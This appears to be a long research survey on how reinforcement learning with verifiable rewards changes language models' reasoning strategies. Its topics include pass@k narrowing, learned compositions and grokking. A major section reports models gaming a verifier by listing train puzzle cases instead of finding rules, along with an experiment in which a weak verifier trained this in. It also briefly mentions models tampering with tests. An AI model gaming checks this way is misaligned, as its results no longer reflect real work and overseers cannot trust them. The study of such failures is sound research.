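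Correct rewards can push a model the other way, from code to ordinary language. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports this for the general Qwen2.5 model, and *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports it for Qwen2.5-Math, which ended up using language almost exclusively. This probably helped Qwen2.5-Math on AIME and MATH-500, where language had been more accurate from the start, but the model got worse on Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions where code had worked better. Unlike the model in *Select and Improve*, Qwen2.5-Math didn't learn to use each strategy on the problems it suited.

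### Strategies that ordinary sampling rarely shows

A few tokens can determine which strategy a model follows. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve 120 AIME problems, but replaced its token wherever the version trained with reinforcement learning would have chosen a different one. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The base model could evidently carry out much of the better reasoning once something had started it off.

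In September 2026, Cui, Long and colleagues, in *The Model Knows Another Way*, examined this at the level of whole strategies. They grouped Qwen2.5 models' solutions by their internal vectors and identified five strategies that a short instruction could reliably bring out:

- breaking the problem into steps
- setting up equations
- applying a known formula
- working backward from the answer
- considering how the solution would change if a condition were different

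A model given the same problem repeatedly usually kept to one strategy. When all of its initial attempts had failed, further attempts with that strategy solved fewer problems than the same number of attempts with the best alternative. Repeated failures therefore don't show that the model can't solve the problem. However, the researchers picked the best alternative after seeing the results, so this comparison gives only an upper limit on how much switching could help.

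Cui and colleagues also built a training method that tries different strategies and doesn't require knowing the best one in advance. Without strategy instructions, the model trained this way solved 26% of the test problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, compared with 17% for GRPO with the same number of training attempts. For the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose less, from 34.6% with GRPO to 36.9% with the new method. They tested only Qwen2.5 models.

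During ordinary GRPO, the model began using some strategies without being instructed to. Others, which it hadn't begun using on its own, became harder to elicit even with an instruction. Huang and colleagues describe a more severe case in which accuracy collapsed late in training as models lost access to distinct strategies. They proved, under assumptions about the learning rate and the length of solutions, that GRPO concentrates on one strategy for each problem, and that a fixed penalty for moving away from the reference model can't always prevent this. A model could still use different strategies for different problems, as in *Select and Improve*, but it would have fewer left to try when its usual one failed.

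A person can learn a better method by being told about it, without first finding it by chance. Someone adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time can be told that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and use the idea at once. They can probably use it again the next day on the numbers from 1 to 200.

A language model can also follow such an explanation in its input, but doing so doesn't change its parameters. In a new conversation without the explanation, it is as likely to add the numbers one by one as it was before. Developers can change that by training the model on worked examples, as Gandhi and colleagues did with Llama, or by using an instruction to produce successful attempts and then training the model to write them without the instruction, as Cui and colleagues did.

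## Whether reinforcement learning produces new strategies

Most of the training runs described so far made a model use one of its existing strategies more often. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also give a model a strategy it didn't have. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "new", which can mean at least three things:

- The base model wouldn't produce the strategy in any number of attempts that someone could afford to sample.
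- The base model could already carry out each step, but it didn't combine the steps in this way.
- No person knew the strategy.

A strategy can be new in one of these senses but not another. If a base model writes an unpublished proof once in ten thousand attempts, the proof is new to people, but the model could already produce it before reinforcement learning. If a small model learns long division during reinforcement learning, the method is new only to the model.

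### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known argument that reinforcement learning adds no new strategies. The paper compares base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva science questions, the solve rate of a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points higher than that of its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Results were similar on programming tasks and problems with images.

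Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. On a hypothetical test with two problems, for example, training could make the model much better at problem A but nearly eliminate its rare correct answers to problem B.

| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16.0% | 54.6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

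The model trained with reinforcement learning is the better choice for someone who asks each question once, but the base model is better for someone who can sample 256 answers and check them automatically.

With enough attempts, a base model might reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

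They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 would mean that the base model was certain of every token. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, about as low as the base model's own more typical solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already have written them.

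The perplexity evidence is weaker than the pass@k results. It covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens, so one very improbable step may barely raise it. For example, a solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a perplexity of 1.25. If one decisive token instead has a probability of one in a million, the solution becomes 800,000 times less probable, but its perplexity rises only to 1.27.

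Less random sampling doesn't fully explain the narrowing. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's, and it still fell behind the base model at high $k$. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. The pass@k test can therefore detect an expansion when a stronger teacher supplies one.

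### Solutions gained and lost during training

A model whose pass@256 falls may still solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but fewer than it lost. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues tracked results on individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems). They tested it on 976 other problems, including 265 that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts each.

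After two epochs, the model solved 70 of those 265 problems at least once in 256 attempts. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Many of the gains could be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of producing no correct answer in 256 attempts, so it could look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next. If training changed nothing and the two tests together produced $c$ correct answers, the probability that all of them came from the second test would be

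$$\binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c}$$

This probability is 50% for one correct answer and about 3% for five. Of the 70 early gains, 43 rested on a single correct answer and only three had five or more. Chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains, but by the end of training, 32 of the lost problems were ones the base model had solved at least five times, while only three of the gained problems had at least five correct answers. The losses are therefore much better established than the gains.

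Suqin Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining, which means continuing to train on problems the model already solves often enough for the measure in question. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it can make rare solutions to other problems less likely. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

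To test this explanation, they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Basic GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but their algorithm makes every failed attempt less likely. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, whereas training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. They also built a method that concentrates on problems with few successes. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the two larger of the harder benchmarks, it roughly matched the base model, so its benefit there was mostly in preventing a decline. Each result comes from a single training run.

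Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, describes how training could erase a rare correct answer without penalizing it. If 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, a group of eight attempts contains no correct one 92% of the time. GRPO then gets no information from that problem, but updates from other problems keep changing the same parameters. Before training can reinforce the correct answer, these updates may make it too rare to appear.

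When Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times, average pass@1 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The fall in pass@256 is about the size of the variation between runs. Zhou also counted 654 lost problems among those the base model rarely solved, but only 201 among all problems. These counts conflict, so they can't show how common the losses are.

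Zhou's remedy was to sample eight attempts at each problem from the base model and, if all failed, keep the trained model close to the base model on that problem instead of applying GRPO. Pass@256 rose to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%. Suqin Yuan and colleagues instead trained most on problems that had no successes. Both results are possible if the damage comes from training on problems the model already solves, because Suqin Yuan and colleagues reduced that training and Zhou protected the other problems from its effects.

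### New combinations of known steps

If a base model already solves most test problems given enough attempts, further learning can raise its pass@k only slightly. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a task on which they controlled what the model knew. They wrote 25 functions that change strings of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes consecutive repeats, so "aab" becomes "ab", while func_15 puts marks around each character, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»", but the reverse order gives "«a»«a»«b»".

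Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately from worked examples. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row. They tested it on functions left out of this second stage.

After this training, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on three-function problems near zero. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the two-function problems raised three-function accuracy by less than one percentage point. In this experiment, the improvement therefore depended on both the combined problems and reinforcement learning.

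When allowed many attempts, the trained model also solved more of the hardest problems, on which the base model's pass@k was near zero. That is difficult to explain as more frequent use of solutions the base model already had. The skill was still incomplete, because a model that got each function right 90% of the time and chained them perfectly would solve 73% of the three-function problems.

Learning to combine string functions also helped on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. After this training, a model that had learned Countdown's basic steps but had never practiced combining them solved 35% of three-step problems.

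*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this result with a transformer trained from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, so the researchers knew all of its training data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more samples. Larger models can also extend combinations they were trained on. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part mathematics problems to the training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 46.4% to 73.7%.

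Practicing skills separately seems to be less useful than practicing them together. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improved individual skills more than practice on individual skills improved performance on combined tasks.

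The model in *Select and Improve* learned to chain problems only if its worked examples already included chains, which these results don't fully explain. One possible reason is that Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning with chains of three to five problems, while Lifan Yuan and colleagues started with two functions. A model that has never chained anything will occasionally get two steps right, which gives training something to reinforce, but it may almost never get five right.

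Some combinations are also harder to learn than others of the same size. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked which kinds of expression a model learned to write in Countdown. The model learned balanced expressions, such as $(a+b)\times(c+d)$, before deeply nested ones, and it continued to have trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in $a-(b-(c-d))$. This may be because the model writes from left to right and has to write $a$ before the part that determines whether $a$ is useful.

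Reinforcement learning can also discard useful steps while combining others. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, a model learned to build longer chains of calculation and checking, but it proposed hypotheses and backtracked less often. An extra reward for unusual correct solutions restored those steps and raised pass@32 on hard mathematics problems by 7 percentage points.

### A puzzle the base model never solved

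The clearest experiment on strategies that ordinary sampling can't find uses a programming puzzle based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game. Players use only two kinds of component to build a factory that sorts robots by the colors on a tape. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) turned the game into a new programming language with new puzzles. In one type of puzzle, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

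Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 such puzzles in 128 attempts at each, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.025%. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because it had almost no successes to reinforce.

The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a program sorted correctly. The model improved at first but stalled with almost no complete solutions. They next switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly to nearly 100%, a pattern that Sun and colleagues call grokking.

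The base model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each, a realistic number, and after reinforcement learning the model solved nearly all of them. This improvement is far larger than the gains in the overtraining study that depended on one lucky answer, although no finite test can prove that the base model's chance of success was exactly zero. The strategy probably wasn't new to people, because computer scientists have long known how to recognize a sequence by tracking how much of it has appeared so far.

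Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models could often extend their skills to harder scenes, or combine handling a rotating object with handling a rotating container. They did poorly when a special starting position made the motion repeat exactly and the problem needed a different approach. *OMEGA* reports a similar failure in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new strategy.

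Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a project that ran reinforcement learning for longer than usual, as evidence for expansion. ProRL improved results on visual puzzles built from letters, which the base model had done poorly on. These puzzles were unlike the mathematics problems in most of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, and the base model's poor performance left more room for improvement.

### Internal features that appear during training

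Researchers can also look for new strategies inside the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The study scored how strongly each feature was associated with words typical of reasoning, and found 13 features that scored near zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly above zero at the end.

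One feature was active on the phrase "The final answer is", and another on "we can write" before a new equation. A third was active at the start of steps such as "Identify the condition", and a fourth on words such as "test" and "using". The researchers interpret these features as reasoning behaviors that the base model didn't have.

The features are weak evidence that reinforcement learning produced new strategies. They were derived from the final model, so they may describe it better than earlier ones. The measurements also start at training step 2, so they leave out the base model. And phrases like "The final answer is" are common in ordinary mathematical writing, so the base model could almost certainly produce them. The features show that training changed the model's internal activity in a consistent way, but the change could come from writing familiar phrases more often. Stronger evidence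 would be that the base model can't solve certain problems even with many attempts, and that switching off one of these features makes the trained model fail on them too.

### Discoveries that were new to people

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37 in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move turned out to be strong. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Yue argued that openly published reinforcement learning had not yet produced anything comparable in language models. Even Magistral-medium, a model close to the strongest of its time, had not overtaken its base model when both were allowed many attempts at each problem. Yue's explanation was that there are vastly more possible texts than games of Go, so a language model depends on pretraining to make useful attempts likely and rarely explores far beyond them.

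A language model has since found a method that no person knew. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the method, an algorithm that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on November 23, 2026. It finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the least total length, as when joining a group of towns with the least cable. The algorithm runs in linear time, so doubling the size of the network roughly doubles the work, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had known a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices since the 1990s, but whether one could exist without random choices had been an open question for decades.

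Aaronson reports that the three researchers described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. This is strong evidence that a language model can produce a strategy unknown to people. It is more direct than the Riemann hypothesis proof that Alpöge found with Claude, because Alpöge guided that search.

The algorithm isn't evidence that reinforcement learning created the strategy. Pretraining also shapes what a model can do, and Khanna and colleagues set out to solve a problem, not to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with the model as it was before reinforcement learning. We can't tell from a single success how many attempts failed. If the base model would have found the same ideas once in a million attempts, reinforcement learning may have made an already possible discovery practical. The algorithm could also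 be a new combination of known techniques, as many human discoveries are.

OpenAI could test whether reinforcement learning produced a new strategy by giving the base model the same problem, tools and computing budget, and checking its answers in the same way. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the base model may never have learned to use tools or work on one problem for hours, so it might fail even if it could produce each of the necessary ideas.

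### Where the two sides agree

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing skills when problems are easy or the training setup is weak. Lifan Yuan and colleagues expect a model to learn little new on tasks where the base model already does well. Yue suggested in the 2025 talk that models could go further by learning to combine skills on progressively harder problems and by getting feedback before completing a solution. Combined problems and partial credit accounted for the gains in the string and Manufactoria experiments.

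Both sides therefore accept that ordinary training on familiar problems mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and that different tasks and rewards could teach a model more. They disagree about whether a learned combination of old steps counts as a new strategy. It is also unknown how often the leading companies' much larger training runs produce such combinations, because the controlled experiments used small models and the companies rarely publish comparisons with their base models.

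## Listing cases instead of finding a rule

A model that can work out an answer from the structure of a problem may still list or try cases one by one. Two experiments from 2026 examined when reinforcement learning leads to this. In one, listing the cases was enough to earn the full reward. In the other, the model still tried cases on harder problems, though this mostly failed.

### Why listing tempts a model more than a person

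Checking a guess is usually easier than deriving an answer, so people who are stuck on a puzzle often start guessing. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Creativity or Brute Force?* that models have more computing power for this than people do. Boredom also doesn't limit how many guesses a model makes.

Han and colleagues gave seven models 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers, and had OpenAI's o3 judge whether each solution relied on brute force. Every model sometimes used brute force on puzzles whose published human solution didn't, though the stronger models did so less often. Hints and an instruction to reason rigorously and avoid guessing each reduced it. Brute force was also more common on puzzles where the model couldn't accurately summarize the human solution, so models may often guess because they can't find the key insight. The comparison probably exaggerates how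 much models and people differ, because a published solution doesn't show what people tried first.

People also seem to find lists awkward as rules. A list of ten trains is a rule with ten parts joined by "or". Experiments in the 1950s found that people needed more trials to learn concepts defined by "or", such as "red or short", than ones defined by "and", such as "red and short".

### The train puzzles

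The red-car puzzle illustrates a much larger set of train puzzles in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025), which has 20 levels of difficulty. The easiest level has one eastbound and one westbound train, and the hardest has 16 of each. The intended rule grows from one condition to five, and conditions can concern features such as a car's color, length, walls, roof or load.

The model answers in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The red-car rule looks like this:

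```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
```

In words, train T is eastbound if it has a car C that is red. The prompt asks for the shortest rule of this form that works.

Finding the rule gets harder much faster than listing the trains. If each condition could use any of 30 features, there would be 30 possible rules with one condition and 142,506 with five. The list grows only from one eastbound train to 16, and it doesn't need to include the westbound trains because Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false.

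Helff and colleagues found two kinds of listing in the models' answers. GPT-5 mini answered one puzzle by simply naming the eastbound trains:

```
eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1). ... eastbound(train9).
```

GPT-5 answered another with something that looks more like a rule:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ... ; has_car(T,car10_1).
```

The semicolons mean "or", and every car has its own name, so naming a car identifies its train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to hide the list. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires an answer beginning with `eastbound(T) :-`, and this is how to write a list in that form. OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5's full reasoning, and the answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

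### The renaming test

People and models can write the same rule in many ways, so a verifier runs the answer as a program and checks whether it labels every train correctly, rather than simply comparing it with the intended rule. This check, which Helff and colleagues call extensional verification, accepts a list of the cases as well as the rule.

Their alternative, isomorphic verification, runs the same answer on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. A rule about red cars still works because the puzzle's structure is the same, while a list fails because it names trains that no longer exist.

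| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train with a red car is eastbound | Pass | Pass |
| train0 is eastbound | Pass | Fail |

An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. The model answers only once, so the test works on commercial models whose parameters and reasoning are hidden.

The test catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still list the eastbound trains by description, as in "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car, or a blue car carrying a golden vase, or...". If the descriptions fit no westbound train, this answer passes both checks. A real rule that fits the examples but isn't the intended one, like many of the rules that models gave for the ConceptARC grids, also passes.

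### How often the models listed trains

Helff and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and reasoning effort on 1,000 puzzles each. They counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. The selection rule would predict this pattern for a model trained on such puzzles, because a list always passes and so gains the most over rules where rules usually fail. If a model lists the trains in 2% of its attempts, training pushes it toward listing about 19 times as strongly when its rules succeed 5% of the time as when they succeed 95%.

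One small model, GPT-5 Nano, produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, but the effect of difficulty remains when it is excluded. The other models produced about four shortcuts in the easier levels and 128 in the harder ones.

These are the percentages of puzzles that some of the models passed on the hardest five levels.

| Model | With a rule | With a shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
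| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3 | 74 | 77 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5 Nano found a rule for only 3% of these puzzles, but it would have ranked well above GPT-5 under extensional verification.

Across all levels, GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use some of the additional computation to find and exploit flaws in the verifier. But the share of puzzles GPT-5 mini solved with a rule also rose, from about 55% at low effort to 80% at high effort, or roughly 250 more puzzles. The model may try to find a rule first and list the trains only after failing, which would also explain why GPT-5, the strongest model, produced just four shortcuts.

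Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the eight combinations they classify as having no RLVR, and they conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. The evidence is suggestive, but the groups differ in much more than RLVR. Five of the eight use OpenAI models whose training the researchers had to guess. The other three use Ministral models, which wrote valid Prolog only 47% to 61% of the time and so had fewer chances to pass in any way.

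RLVR also didn't always lead to listing. The three Olmo models' training is public and included RLVR, but two of them produced no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, was trained with reinforcement learning for longer than OLMo-3 32B and produced 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles. That fits the idea that more training makes shortcuts more common, although 13 is a small number.

### Two training runs with different verifiers

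The controlled training experiment is stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 from just before its reinforcement learning and trained two copies on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The only difference was the source of reward, which was the extensional verifier for one copy and the isomorphic verifier for the other.

The researchers scored both copies with both verifiers, on a scale up to 10. In the copy trained with extensional verification, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score leveled off, and the gap was about 3.5 points by the end. If a passing answer earned 10 points and a failing answer earned 0, about 35% of the attempts must have passed only because they depended on names. In the other copy, the two scores stayed almost equal throughout.

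The verifier therefore caused the difference, at least in this pair of runs. The result also helps to interpret the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which produced no shortcuts after its developers' own reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning led the model to list trains when the verifier rewarded lists, but didn't do so automatically.

The experiment covers only one small model, one type of puzzle and one run with each verifier. It can't show that GPT-5 mini learned to list trains in the same way, because outsiders don't know which tasks OpenAI trained it on. The small gap in the second copy rules out only shortcuts that depend on names, since a list of descriptions would raise both scores equally.

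These models only wrote output that the verifier accepted, without altering the verifier, unlike models that tamper with the tests in programming tasks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a way to look for weaknesses in a verifier by testing it before using it to train a model.

### Working backward through a function

In the second experiment, the verifier worked as intended. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model a function's code and one of its outputs, and asked for inputs that produce that output. The inputs and outputs were strings of digits.

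One of their functions replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, ignoring the sign, and replaces the last digit with its difference from the first. The problem might ask for two-digit inputs that produce 22. With derivation, the model works out that the digits must differ by 2, so if the first is 3, the second must be 1 or 5. With enumeration, it tries complete strings such as 00, 01 and 02 and checks each one. Enumeration works quickly here because the third string, 02, is a solution, and 16 of the 100 possible strings are correct.

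Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version of GRPO on 18 functions that can give the same output for several inputs. The outputs had four to six digits, and the model had to find two inputs for each. If a problem asks for $k$ solutions and the model submits $m$, its accuracy is

$$\frac{\min(\text{number of different correct solutions},\,k)}{\max(k,m)}$$

A model that submits ten strings when the problem asks for two can score at most 20% for accuracy, even if both solutions are among them. Accuracy made up 90% of the reward, and following the required format made up the rest.

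The researchers then tested this model, which they call Mono, on six other functions. On tasks of the familiar size, it was right about 91% of the time and used derivation in 85% of its attempts. There were also four harder sets of tasks:

- three to six solutions instead of two
- outputs of six to ten digits
- both of these changes together
- new functions whose inputs and outputs have different lengths

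Asking for more solutions lowered accuracy only slightly, and it stayed above 80%. On each of the other three sets, Mono used derivation less than half the time. Most of its failures came from trying strings until it reached the token limit. Accuracy was lowest on the functions that change the length, at 6%.

Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified the attempts as derivation or enumeration. It agreed with the researchers on 96 of the 100 attempts they checked by hand. The categories are fairly broad, because an attempt that solves most digits from equations and tries a few values for the rest counts as derivation.

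Mono seems to have chosen its strategy very early. A simple classifier could predict the strategy from the model's internal vector at the start of its reasoning, before Mono had analyzed the function. These predictions were more accurate than those based only on the function and type of task. This is a correlation, but it suggests that Mono sometimes started guessing out of habit, without first checking whether the function could be reversed step by step.

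### Adding tasks with one solution

To encourage derivation, Pang and Wang added functions that give a different output for every input, so each problem has exactly one solution. One of these functions reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. If the output is 4821, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 3710, and reversing that gives 0173. The calculation takes two simple steps, but someone guessing would have to find the one correct string among 10,000.

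They trained a second model, called Mixed, on equal amounts of both kinds of task. It was about as accurate as Mono on familiar tasks. On the functions that change the length, Mixed used derivation in 92% of attempts, compared with 48% for Mono, and its accuracy was 25%, compared with 6%. Two more pairs of runs, with different random seeds and training data, gave similar results. Across all three pairs, accuracy on these functions averaged 21.7% for Mixed and 5.3% for Mono.

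This is surprising because the added tasks look less like the harder tests, most of which ask for several solutions. Adding more functions with several solutions didn't help, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. The added tasks weren't consistently harder either, since Mixed's training reward lagged early on but then became similar to the other model's. Training on a different set of functions with several solutions gave the same overall pattern.

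However, a change of strategy can't explain the whole improvement on the length-changing functions. Derivation became about twice as common, while accuracy rose fourfold. At most about one in eight of Mono's derivations succeeded, even if all of its correct answers came from derivation. At least 18% of Mixed's derivations succeeded, even if all of its attempts at enumeration did too. The added tasks probably also taught the model to derive answers more accurately.

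Pang and Wang compared models trained on sets in which a quarter, half or three quarters of the tasks had one solution. The model trained with three quarters used derivation most, but the model trained with half was the most accurate.

To find out why, the researchers examined 128 problems on which the three models gave different results. The model with three quarters made mistakes carrying out its method on 32.8% of them, compared with 24.2% for the model with half. It also gave too few solutions on 11.7%. Because most of its training tasks asked for a single answer, it had less practice at finding several.

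In one of these problems, a function keeps a running total of the input's digits, retains only the last digit of that total, and outputs the last digit of its square at each step. The target output was 119641. The totals could be 1, 1, 3, 4, 2 and 1, whose squares end in the required digits, and the input 102189 produces them. The model began deriving the totals correctly, but then wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly" and gave the inputs 102864 and 926844. Both produce the first three digits of the target but get the fourth wrong.

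### Bits per token

Pang and Wang explain the advantage of derivation by how much information each step provides. If there are $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible answers and $|\mathcal{Y}^*|$ of them are correct, finding a correct one requires

$$D = \log_2 \frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{|\mathcal{Y}^*|}$$

bits. One bit halves the number of candidates. If each of $T$ steps chooses among at most $b$ options, the solver needs $T\log_2 b \geq D$.

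Suppose two of the million possible six-digit strings are correct. Finding one of them requires $\log_2 500{,}000$, or about 18.9 bits. Working out one digit leaves a tenth of the strings and provides about 3.3 bits, so six digits provide 19.9 bits, which is enough. Rejecting a single wrong string provides only about 0.0000014 bits. Someone trying strings one by one in random order would need about 333,000 attempts on average to find a solution.

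Having more correct answers makes a problem easier to guess, but longer strings soon cancel this out. In the running-total function, each digit of the output 119641 allows two possible totals, so the problem has 64 solutions. For similar outputs of other lengths, each added digit would double the number of solutions, but the number of possible strings would grow faster.

| Digits | Possible strings | Solutions | Average blind attempts to find one |
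|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 | 588 |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 | 15,385 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 | 9.8 million |

Each additional digit makes blind search about five times as long but adds only one step to the derivation. A model could search faster by keeping the first few digits when they give the right output, but it would then already be using the structure of the problem.

The measure is easier to apply to idealized steps than to real text. Many tokens in a derivation, such as those in "now consider the next digit", don't rule out any candidates. Pang and Wang didn't measure how many bits the models' actual tokens provided, and they list this as future work.

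### Whether the reward favors efficient steps

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it isn't obvious how it could favor efficient steps. Pang and Wang argue that it does so on average. Let $p_t$ be the model's chance of eventually reaching a correct answer, given the text so far. They prove that, with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, the appropriate credit for the next token is

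$$\Delta p_t = p_{t+1} - p_t$$

A token earns credit if it makes success more likely. With large groups and no clipping, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as an update based on these credits. The researchers conclude that strategies providing more bits per token receive more credit.

The first part of the argument is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Pang and Wang also prove that the credits along an attempt add up to its reward minus the model's initial chance of success. Two successful attempts at the same problem therefore earn the same total credit, even if one takes 200 tokens and the other 8,000.

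Suppose a model chooses derivation half the time and succeeds with it 90% of the time. The other half of the time it chooses enumeration and succeeds 10% of the time. Before it chooses a strategy, its chance of success is therefore 50%. These are the credits in a successful attempt with each strategy.

| Strategy | Credit for choosing it | Credit for the steps that follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
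| Derivation | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Enumeration | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

The steps of the derivation get little credit because the model was already likely to succeed, while a lucky guess gets a lot. Training still favors derivation because choosing it raises the chance of success. If derivation and enumeration both succeeded 90% of the time, choosing either one would get no credit, no matter how many tokens enumeration took.

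The same number of bits can also earn different amounts of credit. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and raising it from 10% to 100% both provide about 3.3 bits, but the first earns a credit of 0.009 and the second 0.9.

Bits per token should therefore matter mainly when an inefficient strategy runs out of tokens or makes too many mistakes. Suppose each guess and its check take 50 tokens. The original limit of 8,192 tokens allows 163 guesses, which gives about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the 16 solutions to the four-digit problem. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the chance falls to 15%. If a four-digit problem has only one solution, the chance is under 2% even with the original limit. A derivation of a few hundred tokens would fit easily within either limit.

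Pang and Wang trained another copy of Mono with a limit of 5,000 tokens instead of 8,192, and it used derivation more often on the harder sets. So did a copy trained on problems with extra restrictions, such as forbidding certain values for the first digit. Both results fit their theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that enumeration succeeded less often during training. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could train a model on problems where enumeration is slow but always finishes within the limit. If the simpler explanation is right, this training would not push the model away from enumeration.

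The copies with the shorter limit and the extra restrictions were more accurate than Mixed on only some of the harder sets, and Mixed remained the best overall.

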